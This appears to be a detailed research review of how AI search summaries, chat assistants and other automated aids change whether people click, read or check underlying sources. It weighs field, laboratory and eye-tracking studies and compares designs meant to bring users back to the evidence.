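Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. The table counts clicks on ordinary links to outside websites, leaving out advertisements and Google's own pages.

| | Summaries visible | Summaries hidden |
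|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, when Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without a click, when Google produced a summary | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, when Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The summaries reduced clicks by 38% and made searches without a click a third more common. When Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected, because the extension changed nothing on those pages.

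Out of 100 searches with an AI summary, users opened at least one outside page in 28. They would have done so in 46 if the summary had been hidden. In the other 54, they would have opened no outside page even without the summary, because the results page had told them enough or because they gave up.

Over two weeks, people who saw summaries clicked through to outside pages about 16 times from the affected searches, compared with about 24 times for people who didn't. The summaries did not lead people to search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

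The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. With a summary at the top, people made 0.32 clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the summary was lower down, hiding it made no difference (0.68 against 0.69). This roughly fits the SEEV model, since people see the top of the page first and need extra effort to reach the links below. But Google decides where each summary goes, and it may put summaries lower down when people want a particular website. Even with the summaries hidden, people clicked somewhat more on searches where the summary would have been lower down, which suggests that those searches were different to begin with.

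In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and Sen report slightly larger effects, with clicks falling by 39.8% and searches without a click rising by 34.5%. They also rotated the groups after the first two weeks. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports that people who began to see summaries clicked less and people who stopped seeing them clicked more. PPC Land, another trade publication, reports that the revised analysis found a clear effect only for searches for information. The effect was not significant when people were trying to reach a particular website or buy something, but there were fewer of these searches, so the estimates are less certain.

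People were about equally satisfied with and without summaries, rating Google around 4 out of 5 overall, for the quality of the information and for how easy it was to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visits away from publishers without noticeably improving the user's experience. However, people rated two weeks of searching as a whole, and fewer than half of their searches involved a summary, so the ratings might have missed a small benefit from each one. The ratings also don't show whether people found correct answers, since a false answer can be just as satisfying as a true one.

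The summaries reduced clicks by about 0.28 per search among people who had said before the experiment that they were comfortable using AI tools, and by 0.15 among others. Trust in AI-generated information made no significant difference. The students in Skitka's study likewise relied on their aid more than their estimates of its reliability would suggest, so asking people how much they trust an aid may be a poor way to predict whether they will look at the underlying evidence.

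Across all searches, people in AI Mode clicked least, at 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.52 for the normal page. But many of them uninstalled the extension or bypassed it, so those who stayed are not comparable with the other groups. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### Clicks outside the experiment

Two studies of ordinary web traffic also found fewer clicks when a summary appeared, though neither could control who saw one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a page had a summary, people clicked a search result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary on about 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked a search result on 15% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with a summary (26% against 16%).

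When the researchers' employer, Pew Research Center, first published these findings in 2025, Google criticised "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. One possible problem is that summaries tend to appear for long queries and for questions, and people might click on fewer results for those anyway. The differences remained significant after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and wording of queries, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

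When Agarwal and Sen hid the summaries in their experiment, people clicked nearly as often in searches that would have had one as in other searches (0.61 against 0.66). At least for these people, the summary itself seems to explain most of the difference in clicks, and the kind of search only a small part.

Another weakness of Pew Research Center's method is that it reran people's searches in April, up to six weeks after the originals, to see what was on each page. Pew explains that it had received only the addresses people visited. Some pages it counted as having a summary may not have had one when the person searched, and some it counted as having none may have had one. Random errors of this kind would usually make pages with and without summaries look more alike, so the true difference may be larger than the reported one. The delay could also have made clicks look rarer overall, because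 a link that someone clicked may no longer have been among the results when Pew reran the search.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Google introduced AI summaries for all US users in May 2024, but not for the European markets where most readers of the German and French editions live. From then until the end of the year, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

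A fall of 5% looks small beside 38%, but most visits to English Wikipedia could not have involved a summary. About 40% of its traffic comes from the United States, and Google has about 90% of the search market. If Google produced summaries for a share s of searches and each summary reduced clicks by 40%, visits should fall by about

0.40 × 0.90 × s × 0.40.

The expected fall is 2.6% with Pew's figure for s (18%) and 6.0% with Agarwal and Sen's (42%). The observed fall lies between the two, so the studies are roughly consistent. The calculation leaves out readers in other countries, some of whom also began to see summaries in 2024, and it assumes that searches leading to Wikipedia are typical.

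Google says that summaries help people discover websites. It told PPC Land that it had "not observed significant drops in aggregate web traffic". Total traffic could hold steady even if each summary reduced clicks, because people may search more for other reasons or some websites may gain what others lose. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and more people commenting on Reddit, a discussion site that the summaries often link to.

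### Do fewer clicks mean less checking?

People open a page mainly to find the answer, unless a summary has already given it to them, in which case they may want to check it or learn more. Agarwal and Sen's experiment therefore shows that people read fewer sources when they get a summary, but not how many of the lost visits would have been checks. Some of those visits could have been from people who would have opened the first result and believed it without checking.

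Clicks on the sources cited in a summary are a closer measure of whether users check it. These clicks are rare in Pew's data, and Agarwal and Sen found that cited links produced only about 8% of all clicks. But this measure can miss some checking, because users can often open the same pages from the ordinary results, or compare the summary with the short extracts there without clicking.

Eye tracking can show whether people at least look at those extracts. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people ten search tasks on imitation Google pages with a summary at the top. On each page, people spent an average of 27.3 seconds looking at the summary and 14.8 seconds on the ten results below it, although the results contained nearly three times as many words. They spent about 170 milliseconds per word on the summary and 34 on the results, too little time to have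 read most of the results' text.

Eight of the 33 people who answered written questions mentioned a need to check the summaries, and one described using the ordinary search results to "cross-check the information". Click counts would not include any checks people made by reading only the extracts in those results.

Every page in this experiment had a summary, so we can't tell how people would have read the same pages without one. In an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, the first result received 31% of looking time on pages with only ordinary results and 20% on pages with one short direct answer at the top. Allawati and colleagues compare these figures with 9% on their own pages. The pages and participants differed between the studies, so the summary may not explain the whole decline. Allawati and colleagues also removed the source links from the summaries for technical reasons, so participants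 couldn't check a summary in the most direct way, by following its links.

*Generative AI Summaries Do Not Increase User Engagement* (Rolon-Merette, Yuzan Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared pages with and without summaries. People paid more visual attention to the summaries, but there was no significant difference in how often they clicked. This result may be compatible with Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, despite the apparent conflict. The participants did only a few set tasks each, and half of the tasks concerned buying a product, according to Senecal in *Google's AI-generated search feature hasn't yet changed how users interact*. The field experiment found no clear effect for that kind of search either. Agarwal and Sen also observed about 70,000 real searches, so they could detect a difference that a small laboratory study would easily miss.

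Clicks may also fall less when people are looking for documents rather than answers, because a summary can't replace the sources they are trying to collect. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 30 social scientists and students to find relevant publications and data. Participants opened an average of 3.8 results with a summary and 4.7 without, but the difference was not significant.

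Chat systems have no ordinary search results below the answer, so checking it usually means using the references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students ask nine chat systems questions and judge the accuracy of the answers. The researchers recorded how often the students hovered over a reference, which displays a preview in most systems, and how often they clicked on one. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still satisfied with most of the systems, usually rating them above 4 out of 5.

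These students had been asked to judge accuracy, so their low rates are stronger evidence than the same rates would be for casual users. But the questions included why leaves change colour in autumn, and a student who already knows that can judge the answer without opening a source. Also, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if 12% is the share of references clicked, students opened about one source per answer. That would be a reasonable amount of checking for an easy question.

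References may reassure people who never open them. In a 2025 experiment by Li and Aral, reference links and citations increased people's trust in AI search, even when the links were wrong or made up.

### When the source is a video

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that recorded both what people looked at and whether their answers were right. The 917 participants answered questions about news and history in three rounds, each with three videos. The videos lasted under a minute for some participants and one to five minutes for others. Everyone could watch as much or as little as they liked, and about two thirds could also question an AI assistant that had access to the videos.

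The researchers knew which part of a video contained each answer, and counted that part as watched if someone had played more than half of it. People without the assistant had watched the relevant part before giving 75.2% of their answers. Among answers from people with the assistant, 25.5% came after watching the relevant part without asking the assistant, and 41.9% came after only asking the assistant. Some came after doing both, but the published breakdown implies that at most 48% came after watching the relevant part.

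This is a large drop in how much people looked at the evidence. It is clearer than the drop in clicks on search pages, because no extract beside the video gave the answer. People asked the assistant more and watched less as the rounds went on. This fits the carelessness loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, but people may simply have learned that they could finish faster with the assistant.

The experiment also measured how often people asked the assistant and then watched the part of the video that could confirm its answer. They did this for 7.9% of answers about short videos and 9.9% of answers about long ones. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a deliberate check, though people who watched first and asked later could also compare the answer with what they had seen.

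People were told to answer however they preferred, so skipping the videos did not count as complacency, but it may still have been automation bias.

### Do people believe more false things?

Most of these studies didn't test whether people formed correct beliefs. Agarwal and Sen, Pew, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan counted visits, and the eye-tracking studies recorded attention and opinions. The video experiment did test people's answers, and it included an assistant designed to be wrong.

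The assistant worked normally for two rounds for about half the people who had one, then gave them plausible but false answers in the third without warning. In that round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video were right only about 20% of the time, and they gave 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% of those about long ones. People who had watched the relevant part did only slightly worse than people without an assistant, by 9.4 percentage points for short videos and 5.1 for long ones.

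People did worse with wrong answers from the assistant than with no assistant. Without one, people who had not watched the relevant part of a long video were still right about half the time, using other parts of the video, general knowledge or guesswork.

People chose for themselves whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference between watchers and non-watchers to watching. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and the deceptive one clearly caused false answers. For long videos, the figures imply that people with it got about 44% of all answers right, compared with roughly 77% for people without an assistant. (The second figure assumes that people watched the relevant part of long videos as often as they did of all videos.)

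People rated their confidence at around 4.5 out of 5 on average, whether they had no assistant, an honest one or a deceptive one. Some people seem to have become suspicious of the deceptive assistant. Its users went on to watch the relevant part of the video after asking it for 15.7% of answers about short videos and 13.8% of those about long ones. They did this more often, and saved less time, than people with the honest assistant.

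The results for health questions are less clear. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) asked 22 people whether four treatments work, before and after using a page with web search on one side and an AI chat on the other. The researchers took the correct answers from systematic reviews of medical trials. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Question | Correct answer | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
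|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

On two of the questions, most people finished with a false belief that they held much more confidently than their original guess. But across all four questions, people were right about as often after searching (61%) as before (64%). They said that a treatment works in 52% of answers before searching and 86% afterwards, which raised accuracy on the two questions where the treatment does work and lowered it on the other two.

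Skipping the sources probably did not cause these errors. On the two questions where people did worse, only 14% and 5% relied on the chat alone, while most used both the chat and the web search. Both the web pages and the chat may have made the treatments sound more effective than they are. Mayerhofer and colleagues had no group that used only web search, so they can't show whether the chat made things worse. They also cite earlier work in which ordinary searching raised people's confidence whether or not they were right. The chat used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and it gave no links to its sources.

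Møller and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people using AI-based search finished faster than people using ordinary search. The AI users were about as accurate when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Møller and colleagues also describe experiments in the United States and Britain in which people learned about as much about politics from chatbots as from ordinary web search. So AI answers leave people with more false beliefs than search does when the answers are wrong and people don't find out, but not generally.

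### When is it sensible to skip the sources?

If an answer is right, opening its sources mostly adds time. In the video experiment, people who had an honest assistant and did not watch the relevant part of a long video were right about 85% of the time, compared with 86% for people who had no assistant and did watch it. People with an honest assistant also finished the long-video rounds between 16% and 37% sooner.

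These figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable the assistant had to be. With long videos, people were right on about 88% of all answers when the assistant was honest and 44% when it was deceptive, compared with 77% when they had no assistant. If r is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, it improves accuracy when

0.88r + 0.44(1 − r) > 0.77,

or when r is above about 75%. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would raise people's accuracy from 77% to about 86%, even if they kept checking as little as they did. This assumes that its mistakes would be as plausible as the false answers in the experiment. If they were easier to spot, an even less reliable assistant would be worth using.

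An average of this kind counts every mistake equally, but a wrong answer about a medicine can do far more harm than one about the Olympic rings. Summaries also appear for serious questions. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit in which Google showed them for 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy. In the audit, these summaries gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

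Google defends the loss of clicks on similar grounds. Liz Reid, who heads its search business, has said that summaries reduce "bounce clicks", visits that end almost as soon as they begin. If so, people would have learned little from the pages they no longer open. The revised field experiment doesn't support this. According to PPC Land, people who saw summaries and people who didn't were about equally likely to return to the results with the back button or to leave within ten seconds, and they spent about the same time on the pages they opened. The lost visits therefore seem to have been much like the others. But a long visit isn't always useful, since someone may spend two minutes on a page to find one fact that the summary would have given them at once.

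People who skip the sources may also miss information they had not thought to ask about, an effect similar to that of a perfect cue in a visual search. Someone who opens a page to find one fact may come across a warning, an exception or a disagreement. An accurate summary can leave these out, and it contains no false statement to alert the user.

People can also check selectively, opening the sources only when a question is hard or the stakes are high, and weak evidence suggests that they do. In Allawati and colleagues' study, people spent longer on the ordinary results when a task required understanding (18.5 seconds) than when they only had to find a fact (13.5 seconds). However, they spent only 14.1 seconds when a task required analysis, which should be harder still.

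However, the video experiment suggests that people often can't tell which answers need checking. Those who relied on the deceptive assistant without watching the video were wrong about four times in five and still felt confident. They had some reason to trust it, since they had already seen it work for two rounds.

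## Which designs and instructions bring people back to the evidence?

A remedy can lead people to examine more evidence, make fewer errors, or both. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about errors led people to open more pages but not to choose significantly better applicants. People who distrust everything the aid displays can make fewer errors without checking more, but they will also reject some correct advice.

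### Making people answer for their accuracy

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people rely less blindly on an aid when they have to answer for their performance. Of their 181 participants, those accountable for accuracy checked the aid more and made fewer errors, but accountability for speed had neither benefit.

Accountability could work by directing attention to the evidence or by making people try harder at everything. According to Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Skitka and her colleagues described it as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine that information in more complex ways. On this description, accountable people look at more information and also think harder about it.

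Accountability for speed didn't help, which suggests that people put their effort into whatever they had to answer for, rather than just trying harder in general. But checking takes time, so people accountable for speed had a reason to skip it. They may have tried just as hard as those accountable for accuracy and lost the benefit by hurrying.

The increase in checking can't settle the question either, because people who try harder at a task usually check more. A better test would display the contradicting evidence next to the advice, so that nobody had to look for it. If accountability still reduced errors, it must do more than get people to look at the evidence.

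Wilkins's own experiment gives a little evidence about effort. Forty people played a simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their scores, but not in how demanding they found the work. Accountability may therefore change behaviour without making a task feel harder. However, the second group may have taken the game less seriously, and the game did not measure checking.

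How and when people are told they will be held accountable probably matters. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helped most when people learned about it before deciding and did not know who would judge them. Professionals often do know. They may also feel accountable already, which could explain why Mosier and colleagues' attempt to make airline pilots feel more accountable did not significantly change their performance. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effect lasts, since most of the experiments were short.

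### Training, prompts and a second person

Skitka also tested whether a colleague, a reminder or better training would help. In this experiment, 144 students used the same flight simulation as in her comparison of people with and without an aid. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and the map, and did multiplication problems in between.

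Each student received one of three kinds of instruction. The first group learned that they could verify the aid's messages, and the second group learned that they had to. The third group also had to verify every message, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

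Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of a possible six. Only the instructions affected commission errors:

| Instructions | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus training about automation bias | 2.59 |

*Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published version of the experiment, likewise reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that teams did no better than individuals.

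The evidence for training is weaker than Skitka's statistics suggest. She reports an F value of 12.80, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. With 32 individuals or pairs in each group, her averages and standard deviations give an F value of only about 3.8. The overall result would still be statistically significant, but the difference between the trained students and those who were only ordered to verify would not be, so training about automation bias may have added little to a firm order to check.

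Skitka did not record whether students looked at the gauges, so we don't know whether training worked by increasing checking. She also reported only the two kinds of error in this experiment, so we can't rule out that trained students became warier of every message and ignored more of the correct ones.

Training may have reduced only commission errors because a wrong instruction gives the student something to check. When the aid displays nothing, the student has to remember to keep watching the gauges. The "Verify" prompt had the same limitation, since it appeared only with the aid's messages. It also appeared with both right and wrong messages, so it didn't help students decide which ones to check.

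The second person's failure to reduce errors is more surprising. If each member of a pair had missed 31% of unannounced events (the overall average) independently of the other, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. Pairs would then have made about 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85, and the experiment was large enough that a drop of this size would probably have been obvious. The multiplication problems may have kept the second student too busy to watch. Each student may also have relied on the other, or both on the aid. Skitka cites an experiment on spotting brief flashes on a screen, in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

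Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots in a parallel NASA study. That study tested only two-person crews, so it can't show whether crews did better than a pilot alone.

Experiencing an aid's failures in training seems to work better than hearing about them, though it helps mainly against the kind of failure a person has experienced.

### Seeing the aid second

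An aid may have less influence on people who have already formed their own view of the evidence. This is the argument for showing radiologists the AI's marks only after they have searched the scan themselves. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers when they saw the marks after their own search.

Showing the marks only on request is a milder version of the same remedy, because radiologists can still ask for them at once. In Gommers's randomised experiment, radiologists found slightly more of the cancers that the AI had missed when they had to request the marks than when the marks appeared immediately, but the difference could be due to chance.

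Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of showing an AI summary before or after the evidence behind it. They showed 278 people the Amazon descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Each person then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the same material in reverse order. The researchers had edited the summaries to give each product a positive and a negative version, so some summaries contradicted the reviews. After each step, people rated the product on a five-point scale.

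A summary moved people's ratings towards its verdict by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when it came after them. This difference isn't just due to people giving more weight to whatever they see first. If it were, the reviews should also have lost influence when they came second, but they had about the same influence in either position.

Putting the summary second clearly reduces its influence, but whether that prevents errors depends on which source is right. Wang and colleagues' questions had no correct answers, so their experiment couldn't show whether people made fewer errors. A real summary may draw on thousands of reviews, which could make it a better guide than the four at the top of the page, and discounting it would then be a mistake. Because everyone saw the reviews, the experiment also couldn't test whether people read more of them when the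 summary comes second.

The participants were poor judges of the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating more. People who say they pay little attention to AI summaries may therefore be wrong. Accountability might help, since Wilkins describes an experiment in which people who were held accountable gave less weight to the first information they received.

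### Marking what may be wrong

Aids usually mark what the user should look at, but they can also mark where their own output may be unreliable. Fortune (2024) describes an Accenture experiment in which people reviewed AI-written text. One group saw highlights marking passages as correct, possibly wrong or missing something. Another saw only the error and omission highlights, and a third saw none. Full highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down. Highlighting only the possible problems seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and speed.

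The designers wanted the highlights to slow people down and make them think, but people could have found more errors just by reading the highlighted passages. In that case, the highlights have the same weakness as the marks on a mammogram, because a user who learns to look for errors in highlighted text may be more likely to miss errors elsewhere. A useful test would compare how many errors people find in unhighlighted passages when other passages are highlighted and when none are.

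Graded highlights might reduce this problem because they leave no sharp boundary between what to check and what to ignore. Warden cites experiments with vaguer cues, which support the idea indirectly.

### Passages or explanations?

When an AI takes an answer from a long document, a designer can help the user check it by giving them the whole document, a few relevant passages or an explanation of why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these three aids in a study of 162 people, split into three groups of 54. Everyone judged 15 AI-written answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. The second got only the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and the third got only an AI-written explanation.

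The researchers report the first three rows of this table. The last two are estimates from their figures.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

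The estimates use the fact that people judge correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. Let d be the share of wrong answers that people catch. Accepted right answers count towards both accuracy and acceptance, so they cancel out when we subtract one from the other:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3d − 0.3(1 − d).

For the group with explanations, the left side is 0.808 − 0.865, which gives a d of about 0.40.

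The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People with explanations accepted most of the wrong answers, while people with passages caught most of them but rejected about one right answer in six. Under the standard signal detection model, the groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (a separation of 2.0 standard deviations with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations), so the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong.

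The best design therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people kept judging in the same way, explanations would lead to more correct judgments than the full article whenever the AI was wrong less than about 18% of the time. But this comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and accepting a false answer is often worse than rejecting a true one.

Passages worked less well for complicated answers. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but not significantly. Three paragraphs may leave out something a person needs to check a summary of the whole article.

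An explanation is another AI's account of the evidence, not really the underlying evidence. People who saw explanations did not trust them more than others trusted the passages or the article. But they rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at an average of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with passages. So an explanation can make people trust the answer it accompanies. Some of the explanations argued that a wrong answer was wrong, and people might have caught fewer errors without those.

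Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people had not opened enough of the supporting material, and replaced participants who repeatedly opened too little. Their results therefore show what people do with each kind of material once they open it. Outside an experiment, a short passage might also help because more people would bother to read it.

### Making sources easier to see

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested whether people look at sources more when a chat system displays them prominently. They asked 394 people to research a controversial question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The other groups had the same source details in one of four layouts:

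| Layout | Hovers per person | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|
| List that opens with a click | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Card that appears when the user points at a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| Cards below the answer | 26.7 | between 0.32 and 0.85 |
| Cards in a sidebar, next to the matching text | 24.0 | between 0.32 and 0.85 |

People hovered over visible cards about five to seven times as often as over hidden ones. Some of these hovers were probably accidental, because the pointer can easily cross a large card on its way to something else. With every layout, few people opened the sources themselves. The pop-up cards led to the fewest clicks, possibly because the preview told people enough. Previews may therefore lead people to glance at more sources but read fewer.

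People with the sidebar shifted more towards agreeing with the claim they were researching. In the same layout, people also found an answer more credible when it had more citations. Since few people opened a source, most of this credibility must have come from citations they had not read in full. Li and Aral likewise found that even wrong or made-up links increased trust.

The effect on agreement is uncertain because the researchers tested many outcomes and this one was only just significant. Their estimate is also for an answer with no citations, so the effect of a typical answer could be smaller. They did not test whether people's beliefs or essays were accurate, so we can't tell whether visible sources prevented errors.

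*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people examine a citation step by step. Clicking a sentence in an AI answer splits it into separate claims. Selecting a claim shows how many excerpts from the cited papers support or contradict it. The user can then read the excerpts, open a paper at the relevant passage, and expand the citations in that paper.

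Fifteen students, mostly doctoral or medical, used this design for one task and a chat tool that answers questions about papers for another. They had ten minutes to review the evidence for a claim in an AI answer, and then rewrote the claim from memory. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with the new design and 2.87 with the chat tool. The grades for factual correctness were 4.13 and 3.07.

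The students also seem to have taken in more of the evidence with the new design. They correctly answered 51% of questions about whether a piece of evidence had appeared in their sources, compared with 17% after using the chat tool. But the researchers based the questions on evidence listed in the new design, which gave it an advantage. The grades are a fairer comparison because they did not depend on which excerpts the researchers chose.

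The experimenters had told everyone to review the evidence, so the results can't show whether the design would lead people who normally read only the answer to check the evidence. They also don't show how well people would catch an AI's mistakes, although the better grades for correctness are encouraging. An AI sorts the excerpts into supporting and contradicting ones, and a reader who relies on its count may be misled if it misses something. The prototype was too slow for everyday use and needed some human help, so it shows what such a design might achieve under good conditions.

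### A coach that asks questions

Another approach is to teach people to check sources while they search. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that asked users how they would judge a source instead of answering their question. They gave each of 261 people one of three health questions. One group had ordinary search results, another also had an AI summary that gave the wrong answer, and a third had the wrong summary and the chatbot.

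| | Opened at least one result | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 85% | 66% |
| Wrong summary | 64% | 43% |
| Wrong summary and coach | 42% | 52% |

The coach reduced checking, which it was meant to increase. People chatted with it for three minutes on average, usually before they searched, and then fewer of them opened a result. Several complained that it asked too many questions. They may have run out of patience or felt that the conversation was enough research.

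People with the coach still answered correctly nine percentage points more often than those with only the wrong summary, but the difference could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the coach's true effect could be anywhere from six points worse to 24 points better. If it did help, it may have made people more doubtful of the summary without getting them to read anything else.

Reading more might not have helped much, because sending people back to the evidence works only if they find the right evidence. The correct answer to two of the three questions was that the treatment doesn't work, but the extracts on the results page were about twice as likely to give only a "yes" as only a "no". When people's first click was on a result whose extract gave only one of these answers, that answer was "yes" 97% of the time.

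### Which remedies changed both outcomes?

| Remedy | Did people examine more evidence? | Did they make fewer errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| An early failure by the aid | Slightly | Yes |
| Warning about errors (hiring) | Yes | No clear change |
| Training about automation bias | Not measured | Fewer commission errors only |
| "Verify" prompt or second person | Not measured | No clear change |
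| Marks after a first search | The person must search first | Fewer missed cancers |
| Highlights on possible errors | Not measured | Yes, with full highlighting |
| Passages instead of the full article | Not measured | No clear change overall |
| AI explanation instead of the full article | Not measured | More wrong answers accepted |
| Step-by-step citations | Probably | More accurate claims, but no test with planted AI errors |
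| Coach | No, fewer people opened a result | No clear change |
| Visible source cards | More hovering, little reading | Not tested |
| Summary after the reviews | Everyone saw both | Not tested |

In SEEV terms, accountability for accuracy makes the evidence more valuable to the user, and an early failure makes the user expect to find something in it. Most of the new designs for AI answers instead reduce the effort of looking at it. That may help people who already want to check, but those who see no reason to may ignore even a source one click away.

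## Does reduced attention cause the errors or only accompany them?

In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had earlier opened about half of the relevant readings, while students who rejected it had opened nearly 90%. Looking at too few readings may have caused the error. But a student who trusts an aid may both check it less and believe it more readily, in which case opening the remaining readings might not have changed the decision.

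### Three possible causal chains

Suppose a student using AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system, trusts the aid, doesn't open the nitrogen flow reading and accepts a wrong diagnosis. One explanation, the neglect account, is that trust makes the student look less and the missing information causes the error, so the student would have rejected the diagnosis if they had opened the reading.

In the common-cause account, trust in the aid separately makes the student less likely to open the reading and more likely to believe the aid whatever the reading shows. Leaving the reading unopened is then a result of trust and does little harm by itself.

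In the early-decision account, the student accepts the diagnosis as soon as it appears and then sees no point in looking at the evidence, so the neglect results from the decision and does not cause it.

An experimenter could compare these accounts by making people look at the underlying evidence. If neglecting the evidence causes the errors, they should fall to about the rate of people who use the same evidence without an aid. If trust causes both the neglect and the errors, errors should hardly change unless trust changes too. If people decide early, the result is harder to predict, because a clear contradiction might overturn a provisional decision, but someone who has firmly decided may open the reading as a formality and not take it in.

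The accounts are compatible. Trust could make a student look less and also discount what they see, so the useful question is how much of the error rate each account explains.

### Moving the gauges into view

In the early experiments on complacency, the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle, so people may have missed failures just because the gauges were out of the way. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested this by moving the gauges to the centre. In four half-hour sessions over two days, twelve non-pilots did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand while watching for gauge faults that the automation had failed to correct. The automation corrected a constant 87.5% of faults for six of them, and alternated between correcting 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six.

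The constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups both had the gauges in the same central place, but only the constant-reliability group monitored them poorly. A poor position therefore can't explain the difference. Singh and colleagues also found no sign that people were neglecting one task to do better at another.

A central gauge is easier to look at, but people can still look elsewhere, and participants still had to watch the joystick task. Each group had only six people, so a few unusual participants could have affected the result.

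Duley and colleagues (1997), whom Manzey and colleagues cite, tested the first of these problems. They laid the automated task over another task that people had to watch constantly, which kept the automated task in their line of sight. People still missed more failures when the overlaid task was automated than when they did it by hand.

If too few fixations were the whole cause, overlapping the displays should have removed the difference. Clutter can't easily explain the difference either, because the displays overlapped in both conditions. People may instead have withdrawn covert attention, looking at the right part of the screen but processing only the other task. Pilots using a head-up display may do something similar when they follow the guidance symbols and overlook the runway beyond the display.

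However, people could also miss failures in such experiments without any lapse of attention. The automation normally corrects an abnormal gauge, so a person who sees a pointer drift may wait for the correction and run out of time, whereas a person doing the task by hand has no reason to wait.

### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

Drivers of partly automated cars may also see a problem and wait for the car to deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the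 system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes either.

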